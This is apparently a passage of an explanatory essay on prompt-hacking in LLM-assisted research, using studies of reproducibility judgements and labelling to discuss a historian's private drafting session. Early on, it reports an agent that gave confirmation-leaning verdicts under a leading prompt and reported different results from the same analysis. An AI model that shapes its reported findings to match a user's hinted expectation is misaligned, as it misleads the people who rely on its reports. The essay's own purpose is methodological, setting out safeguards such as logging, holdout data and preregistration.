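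A hint about the expected answer can also skew a model's verdicts. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a guide for users of Codex, describes a test in which the agent judged whether published findings could be reproduced. A prompt that leaned towards confirmation raised its accuracy on reproducible findings from 62.1% to 74.1%, but lowered the share of irreproducible findings it caught from 90% to 60%. If every verdict was a yes or a no, the agent was 6.2 times as likely to call a reproducible finding "reproducible" as an irreproducible one with the neutral prompt, but only 1.9 times as likely with the leading one. In a related experiment, a similar hint raised the share of verdicts supporting a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same statistical analysis either way but reported different results from it.

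Agents can search through analyses far faster than people can. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) accepts that they will do so, and proposes logging every attempt and then testing the winning analysis on data not used in the search.

### From a published study to a private session

Most of these experiments limited the model's randomness. Baumann and colleagues set the temperature to 0 throughout, and Thomas and colleagues did so in nine of their 11 configurations. The experiments measured what a researcher can achieve by changing the model, the prompt or the settings, rather than by rerunning the same prompt. Their results therefore apply much more directly to a historian who gets a paragraph about a storm, adds a sentence about wage cuts to the prompt and tries again than to one who regenerates the output five times from the same prompt.

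The two remaining configurations used a temperature of 2. On Grok 4.20, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 with the same prompt increased the share of reviews attributed to an AI from 0% to 6%. But the model gave only one valid answer per review at each setting, so these results don't show how much its answers would have varied between runs.

A prompt-hacker also has a harder job than the historian. The texts in a labelling study are real and a good model labels most of them correctly, so the researcher has to find a prompt whose errors favour the desired result across hundreds of texts. The historian needs only one paragraph, and a model that mentions strikes half the time will nearly always produce it within five draws. Three in ten hypotheses could not be hacked with any combination of the best models and prompts, but that doesn't mean rerolling a single paragraph would fail as often.

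Readers of a published study can ask for the log, rerun the prompt on another model or demand a preregistered plan. The study also has a significance threshold, which allowed Baumann and colleagues to count false effects and compare them with the intended 5%. A private session has no outside readers and no fixed threshold. The curator judges drafts by a feeling that can shift from one draft to the next, so nobody could measure a false-positive rate, and the session can mislead only the curator. On the other hand, the historian's career doesn't depend on a strike, and the historian can stop at any time and look at the rejected drafts.

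The experiments on research also left out what the researchers came to believe, which is the main question in the historian's case. Someone who deliberately tries forty prompts to get a significant result may not be fooled by it. Jessica Hullman raised a similar concern about data analysis in *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, a June 2024 post on Gelman's blog. She wrote that asking models to analyse data, compared with asking them for code, is "closer to letting them tell us what to believe". She also suggested building assistants that keep track of a user's assumptions and interrupt when the user forgets them.

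The historian could use Thomas and colleagues' protocol without a registry. They would write down the prompt and what would count as support for a strike, wait for a new model, and keep its first answer, whatever it was. If the earlier strike paragraph had depended on a lucky draw or a slanted prompt, the new model would often fail to reproduce it. But about a quarter of the false results in each of Thomas and colleagues' two tasks carried over to the next model, and a mistaken newspaper report in every company's training data would carry over much more reliably.
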